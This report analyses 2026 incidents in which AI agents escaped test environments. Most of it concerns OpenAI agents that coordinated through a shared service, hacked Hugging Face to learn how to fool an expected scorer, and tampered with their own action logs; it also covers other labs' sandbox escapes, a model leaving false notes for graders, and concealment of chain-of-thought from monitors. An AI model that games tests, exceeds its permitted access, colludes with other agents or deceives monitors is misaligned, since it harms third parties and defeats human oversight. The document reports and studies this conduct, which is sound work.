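OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with difficult work and collaborate with other agents, and it powered about 95 percent of the agents in the attack.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a closed environment without direct internet access, but all of them could fetch software from one shared internal service.

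The test's designers unintentionally included some tasks that have no solution, because the flaw does not allow a break-in. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On 8 July an agent with an unsolvable task found that it could use the shared service to leave messages for other agents. OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. A few agents acted as coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

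The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because a published paper about the test had led them to expect a scorer that would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They broke into another company largely to learn how to fool that scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have had full marks by 9 July.

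Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. By its count, 97 gave interest in the scorer as a reason, 89 gave a desire for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 gave a desire to help their fellow agents. The investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, which is compatible with these counts because most agents gave several reasons. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

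The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it would mean manipulating a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

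The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on other outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI says that its own customers' data and products were unaffected. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened.

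### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the shared service during training | An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | A security alert led staff to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
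| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the known route, but the leaders of the response did not grasp what the messages meant |
| 7–8 July | Found a new route to the internet within about a day of the restart | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Some kept running at OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown agent, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were safe |
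| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test, link it to Hugging Face and announce the connection |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these weeks as a series of signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The repair in early July may be the most instructive episode. Engineers fixed the software flaw that the agents had used, but the models still tended to look for flaws and soon found another.

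The alert of 19 July came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet, and it concerned OpenAI's own systems rather than the intrusion at Hugging Face. Staff linked the two only when they found credentials that Hugging Face recognised from its own investigation. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

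OpenAI then removed the agents' accounts, rebuilt the affected machines and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. Staff had reported by 23 July that every job using that family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the year's events as "significant loss of control" and said that agents took over a big chunk of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The article also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The July attack arguably meets that definition for a few days, though not the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*. OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs on any of those eleven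 days, but nobody there knew about the attack.

### What the tests had switched off

OpenAI runs this kind of test with protections removed, because a filter that blocked dangerous requests would hide what a model can do. The agents ran without the classifiers that screen cyber requests and without the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial agents. They also ran without the second model that can review risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later ran the test with a commercial product's set-up, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell by up to a hundredfold.

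The attack is therefore poor evidence of how often a paying customer's agent would break into another company, but better evidence about the labs' own research, where the most capable models run with the fewest protections. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a lab runs so many agents. If the reduction applied evenly, it would have left seven attackers instead of 700, and in July it took only one agent to find the first Hugging Face credentials and share them with all the others.

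Missing safeguards also don't explain where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on, sometimes earning a reward for it. In one task, an agent had to give a post on a mock social media site a particular time stamp. The site had no way to do this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. The training program counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks.

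The outside investigators could not examine this history. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions they would answer. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well the safeguards had worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves. The transcripts were so long that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text, but the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they said so. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

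### Breaches at other labs, and later ones at OpenAI

On 30 July, at least three months after the earliest breach, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests going back to April. One of the models had published software that ran on 15 outside systems. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that in some of the year's incidents, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left the environment connected to the internet. An agent that attacks a real company while believing it is simulated may be following its instructions. Anthropic's cases were containment failures, but they are much weaker evidence of misalignment than the July attack, in which agents recognised that they were breaking the rules.

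Meta has disclosed a breach too. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta got out of a test and reached outside organisations' systems. Since three companies were involved, mistakes by one lab's engineers are unlikely to explain them all.

In August, OpenAI learned that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but it did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its network access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused its work more broadly. The harm appears to have been small, but the agent got past the filter less than a month after OpenAI published a plan for closing off routes to the internet.

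Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested what AI agents would do with an impossible task. It says the agents used Google's newest model. The company told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to stop or give up. On 20 October the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that they looked for administrators' passwords and posed as Epoch staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and found their way back to the real site.

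Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, and a decoy it had prepared received more than 36,000 requests. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The agents' instructions practically required persistence, so the case is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted. But no one had told the agents to impersonate anybody, and customers who want a job finished may well write similar instructions.

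OpenAI disclosed more cases in November. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two of them. In one, an internal model worked around the limits of its test environment in search of an internet connection. In the other, a model left false notes for the AI graders assessing it. On 18 November the company reported that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so there was no containment failure. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

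The published cases are probably a small share of the total. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges that the company lost control of agents during tests at least 80 times, according to AndreyEx's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*. That figure is only an allegation, and it depends on which episodes the state includes. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the Hugging Face attack and strengthened its protections. The Decoder reports that METR has separately documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants labs to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

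People have also begun to suspect rogue AI when disruptions have ordinary causes. After disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

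### Trials with a known number of runs

A list of incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many tests went well overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has reported fuller figures for one cyber test. In ten of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in all. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 15 percent. The 19 actions were also concentrated in a few runs, so an agent that had taken one unsanctioned action may have been more likely to take another.

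The institute also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Nothing left the simulation, so these were not containment failures. It is still worrying that the newer model did this more than four times as often. But the figures count completed attacks, so if the older model attempted as many and failed at most of them, the difference would reflect better hacking skills rather than a stronger tendency to break rules. Both rates might also be much lower with the classifiers on.

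### Reading what a model writes to itself

Most of what anyone knows about the agents' motives comes from their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Labs have another model read these notes because they may reveal a plan to cheat before the cheating starts, and because whether an action is innocent can depend on its purpose. METR (2025) used simple monitoring of this kind to catch models gaming its tests, and found that the models knew their users would not want it. OpenAI says that in July its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but monitoring did not yet cover that kind of test.

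The agents did try to deceive. They often looked for ways around automated security checks, and some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face. Of the agents the investigators studied, at least 20 percent considered tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of it as an experiment. They left their written reasoning alone, apparently assuming that no scorer would read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there. A model that lost points for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

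This source of evidence may be getting less reliable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Some said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. The sources are unnamed and gave no figures, so we can't tell whether this is common. OpenAI treats it as a real possibility and built the highest of its three risk tiers around it. More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. An attack like the one in July would then be harder to detect beforehand and much harder to explain afterwards.

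### Ability and tendency

The July attack showed that a large group of agents can break into a professionally defended company without human direction. The agents found previously unknown flaws and took under 13 hours to get from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access. Some also crashed their own runs by mistake, and the group spent days on a problem it could have solved by submitting the answer it already had.

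The agents never had to survive a search, however. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so ending a run also ended the agent. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven main coordinators they had identified were gone by then, and the attack faded. Amodei predicted in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would require agents to keep running after their developer had switched off its own machines.

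There is strong evidence that the agents tend to break rules, but only weak evidence that they tend to resist correction. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, to get information for the rest. One that still had a large budget concluded, "Sacrifice rational." When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents reported the failure to the group and waited. An agent that put its own continued operation first would not behave this way. A pessimist can answer that a group willing to sacrifice its members for a common aim could be harder to stop than one agent trying to save itself. The incident cannot settle the matter, because OpenAI did not try to stop the agents during the attack on Hugging Face.

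### Careless tests or wayward models

Many security specialists see the year's incidents mainly as infrastructure failures. The TechRadar article, by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that instructions to a model cannot make up for weaknesses in the systems around it. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the headlines into an exploited test environment, a misconfigured one, misplaced trust between programs, and a controlled study. It attributes the first three to infrastructure.

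A lot of evidence supports this reading. OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same credentials for one shared service, set them tasks that could not be solved and let some of them run for days. Its staff saw the warning signs and let the tests continue. In Anthropic's cases, the route to the internet was already open. Ordinary precautions, such as separate credentials and an alarm that somebody had to act on, would probably have prevented most of the harm.

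But weak containment explains only how the agents got out. The July agents had instructions to use one particular flaw, recognised that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway. A human tester in the same position would normally have reported that the task was impossible. Either a secure test environment or a model that respected its limits would have prevented the breach, so both safeguards failed. Relying on containment alone is also likely to get harder, because labs are training models to find the kinds of flaws that would let them escape.

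The infrastructure reading is more reassuring about the models than about the companies. If the agents were ordinary software running in a poorly secured environment, the labs could have prevented the breaches with security methods known for decades.

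## Warnings from staff and executives, and how much weight they carry

Labs publish only part of what happens inside them, so outsiders rely partly on what employees and executives choose to tell them. These accounts can be the earliest sign of trouble, because staff work with a model before any customer does. They can also be mistaken or self-serving.

A warning is informative if people are less likely to give it when nothing is wrong. Imagine 1,000 labs, 200 of which are building systems they cannot control. Executives at 160 of those 200 warn the public, but so do executives at 480 of the other 800, because warnings attract attention. Of the labs with warnings, 25% are dangerous, only slightly more than the 20% of all labs. Suppose instead that a researcher gives up a fortune to speak, and that this happens at 20 of the dangerous labs and 16 of the safe ones. These warnings are rare, but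 more than half come from dangerous labs. This invented example leaves out whether the person was in a position to know and whether anybody else can check the claim.

### Protests over military work

In spring 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Project Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned. Google agreed to cancel the project but adopted only part of the policy, since its new principles still allowed military customers.

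The protests of 2026 began with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which collected nearly 900 signatures within days, roughly 100 of them from OpenAI. The signatories feared that the Pentagon would win over each company by convincing it that the others were about to give in. They asked their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. In April, about 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, but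 Google signed a classified deal that month.

Most of these warnings are moral objections rather than disclosures of hidden facts. The terms in dispute were largely public, and an engineer at Google knows little about the Pentagon's plans. The letters show what staff are willing to help build, and readers can judge the argument without trusting the people who make it.

The staff did have relevant knowledge on two points, what their companies can see on classified networks and how reliable the models are. The Google employees argued that their company could not see what happened to its models on those networks, so only a refusal would guarantee that nobody misused them there. The court record in Anthropic's case supports them, since Anthropic could not read the military's prompts either. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among them Google's chief scientist Jeff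 Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that current models make too many errors to select human targets on their own. They gave their names, addressed a court on a subject they work on and took the side of a competitor, which makes their statement more credible than most.

Google's staff had more success in 2018 than in 2026. In 2018 Maven was a small contract, and Google had good reason to keep its AI specialists happy because they were scarce. By April 2026 Google had seen the Pentagon punish a supplier for refusing. The later episode shows that staff cannot count on their influence, though two episodes are too few to prove that they have lost it.

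### From "right to warn" to "Pacing the Frontier"

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter in June 2024 that became known as "right to warn". The Hill reports that six of them stayed anonymous. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies "that may be failing to address these issues." According to Engadget, they asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who voice safety concerns, to support an anonymous channel for warning the public and regulators, to allow open criticism, and to avoid agreements that stop staff from speaking out. The letter contained little evidence itself and did not describe a particular danger that the signatories had seen.

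Executives signed the next large letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and more joined later. They included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

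The signatories say that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement gives no examples of these tools, but one might be a reliable way for countries to check that others have stopped a training run.

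The letter's signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. CNN nevertheless presented the letter as a call to slow down in Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that its wording let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether it is time to act.

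The signatories' comments support his view. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. The letter is good evidence that many well-placed people consider a dangerous acceleration plausible enough to prepare for, but it contains no estimate of how likely they think it is.

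It is also hard to tell how typical the signatories are. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, of whom 70 left a public comment. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so even if all 1,134 signatories had worked there, they would have been about a fifth of its staff. People who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter. The signatures are not independent, because colleagues read the same internal reports and persuade one another. Signing carried little risk at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too.

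### Advertising, and speaking at a cost

Critics have long suspected that executives' warnings are a form of advertising, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Executives may also hope for rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. His co-founder Jack Clark told an audience in Bangkok in October that his children's toys "are regulated more than the literal super intelligence I work on", according to AFP. Such warnings may be true even if the motive is commercial, but they carry limited weight as evidence, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful lab and its leaders would probably make them even if the danger were fairly small. The State of AI, a website about the industry, says Anthropic loses unusually little by discussing existential risk for this reason.

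A warning carries more weight when it goes against the speaker's usual position. Altman had been a leading proponent of faster AI development, but after the Hugging Face breach he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". But he was responding to a public embarrassment, which gave him a reason to sound chastened.

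Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives," as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts. A colleague responded by putting the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Coxon had joined earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares shortly before the company went public.

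That sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a salesman. It is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right. He had spent less than a year at the company, and someone who takes a job out of concern about AI risk probably believes in the risk before starting. His account of how competition squeezes safety work is more valuable than his forecast about human extinction, because he could observe the effects of competition in his own job.

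### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a prospectus that describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that this concern exists even "within our organization".

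The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of danger. The section fills 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors who lose money can sue over a serious risk that the prospectus left out, but have little to complain about if it listed a risk that never came true, so lawyers list almost everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which few people worry about losing control of, yet its risk section runs to 50,400 words, compared with Anthropic's 69,800.

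The same liability should give the filing's statements about past events more weight than its line about humanity. A company takes little legal risk by writing that AI "could" be catastrophic, but it can get into serious trouble for misreporting what has already happened. Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cyber tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic also says that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Regulators do not vouch for the accuracy of either of Anthropic's statements.

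Other passages, none of which helps Anthropic sell shares, support the worry about control in less dramatic terms. Claude writes a large and growing part of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." It also concedes that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and apply safety measures to match.

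Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". This supports the premise that labs would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's IPO filing exaggerates or plays down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The filing's treatment of the Pentagon dispute fits his complaint. Anthropic warns of "significant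 reputational harm" and lost customers, which matter to shareholders, but the people a military might watch or kill with a model's help are not investors and have no claim to disclosure.

### Two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others thought the problems could be fixed. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

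An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson said Anthropic had, for example, delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the statements Axios printed, neither company denied that its staff were worried.

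A source "familiar with the internal debates" could be a researcher who ran the tests or a manager who heard about them in a meeting, and several sources may have repeated the same rumour. Disappointed employees and rivals in an internal dispute also talk to reporters. Even if all two dozen were telling the truth, they may be the most worried of many thousands of people. The most alarming quotation is one researcher's prediction that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

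But employees have an obvious reason to remain anonymous, since they could lose their jobs and perhaps their shares. Parts of the account also match what named sources have said. Anthropic had told investors a month earlier that models were getting better at concealing their behaviour. In September, the head of its alignment research wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". No named source supports the claim that some models are already beyond control in tests. That claim needs figures showing how often this happens, in which tests and with which safeguards switched on.

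After the report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for lawmakers to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Although a hearing would expose the witnesses, it would remove several weaknesses of anonymous testimony, because members could ask witnesses what they had seen themselves, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.

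### Whether researchers elsewhere agree

Surveys are a partial check on self-selection, because the people who run them choose whom to ask. In the largest, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Serious concern therefore extends beyond people who sign letters or have an AI company to promote.

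The survey cannot be used to measure how large the risk is. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, though the invitation did not mention that the survey would ask about extinction. The answers also depended heavily on the question. Researchers asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in general gave a median of 5 percent, while another group, asked about the same outcome specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. A disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from all causes, so these numbers are closer to expressions of concern than to calculations.

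The survey also dates from autumn 2023, before today's agents existed, and most of the respondents had no access to unreleased models. Staff at frontier labs have that access but are less representative, so outsiders have to weigh the staff's knowledge against the respondents' independence. Authorities could reduce the problem by giving all safety staff at every lab the same anonymous survey about what they have observed.

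### What protects staff who speak out

Two kinds of contract term keep employees quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's secrets, such as how it trained a model. Every lab has legitimate reasons for this, since a leaked training method or security flaw could help a rival or a criminal. A non-disparagement agreement mainly protects the company's reputation, by forbidding employees to criticise it even with information that is already public.

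In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risking the loss of equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said the equity made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the terms. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses Anthropic of also putting non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backing off only after the criticism of OpenAI. Silence from former employees in those years is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaints.

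California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some staff stronger protection. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. Employees must have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

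SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a safety tester and a product engineer both see a model copying itself to an outside server, the tester can report it to the attorney general under SB 53, but the engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 protects neither of them if they go to a newspaper. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so it offers little protection to someone who objects to the military's use of a model. Employees with security clearances can go to prison for telling the public about classified work.

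Anthropic's share listing gave its staff another protection, because federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. A researcher who believed Anthropic had misled investors about its safety incidents would therefore be protected if they reported it to the securities regulator. The law would not protect a researcher who reported a dangerous practice that the company had described honestly.

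The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced it in May 2025, alongside a companion bill in the House. The bill would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry, and would protect reports of substantial dangers to public safety or national security even if nobody had broken a law. Employees who lost their jobs for reporting could get them back with double back pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress takes office in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

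## Voluntary safety commitments and how they have held

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to keep future frontier models in-house, or to stop training new ones. In the United States, the companies largely make that decision themselves, under safety rules they wrote and can change. They have also made promises as a group, to two presidents and at an international summit. By the end of 2026, the companies' record was long enough to compare with their promises.

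### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a lab promises to have in place. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules. It put several other capabilities on a research list because they did not yet meet the criteria. These include a model's ability to copy itself, deliberately underperform on tests, and undermine safeguards, which make up much of what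 people fear about loss of control.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for its models. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

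After testing, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews both and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the executives who answer for the company's revenue can also overrule the safety group. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

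GPT-6 Astra was the first model that might have reached the framework's top level, Critical. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that early test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" that level. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, although a company under pressure to release could have used the uncertainty as a reason to carry on. The company moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra before release. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when its models approached the High level in biology.

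OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with its full cyber abilities restricted. A Critical rating allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. It argues that releasing such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed two weaknesses in this design. In July, a month before OpenAI raised the question about Astra, agents running on other models found unknown flaws and broke into a professionally defended company without human direction, which sounds a lot like the definition of Critical. OpenAI could answer that the definition describes one model, whereas the attack took hundreds of agents, and that people can disagree about which targets are well protected. If so, models can do what the threshold describes before anyone rates them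 as having reached it. The other weakness is that the framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The July agents did their damage during a test, when the framework would not yet have required any safeguards for a model rated High.

In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version.

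### The promises of 2023 and 2024

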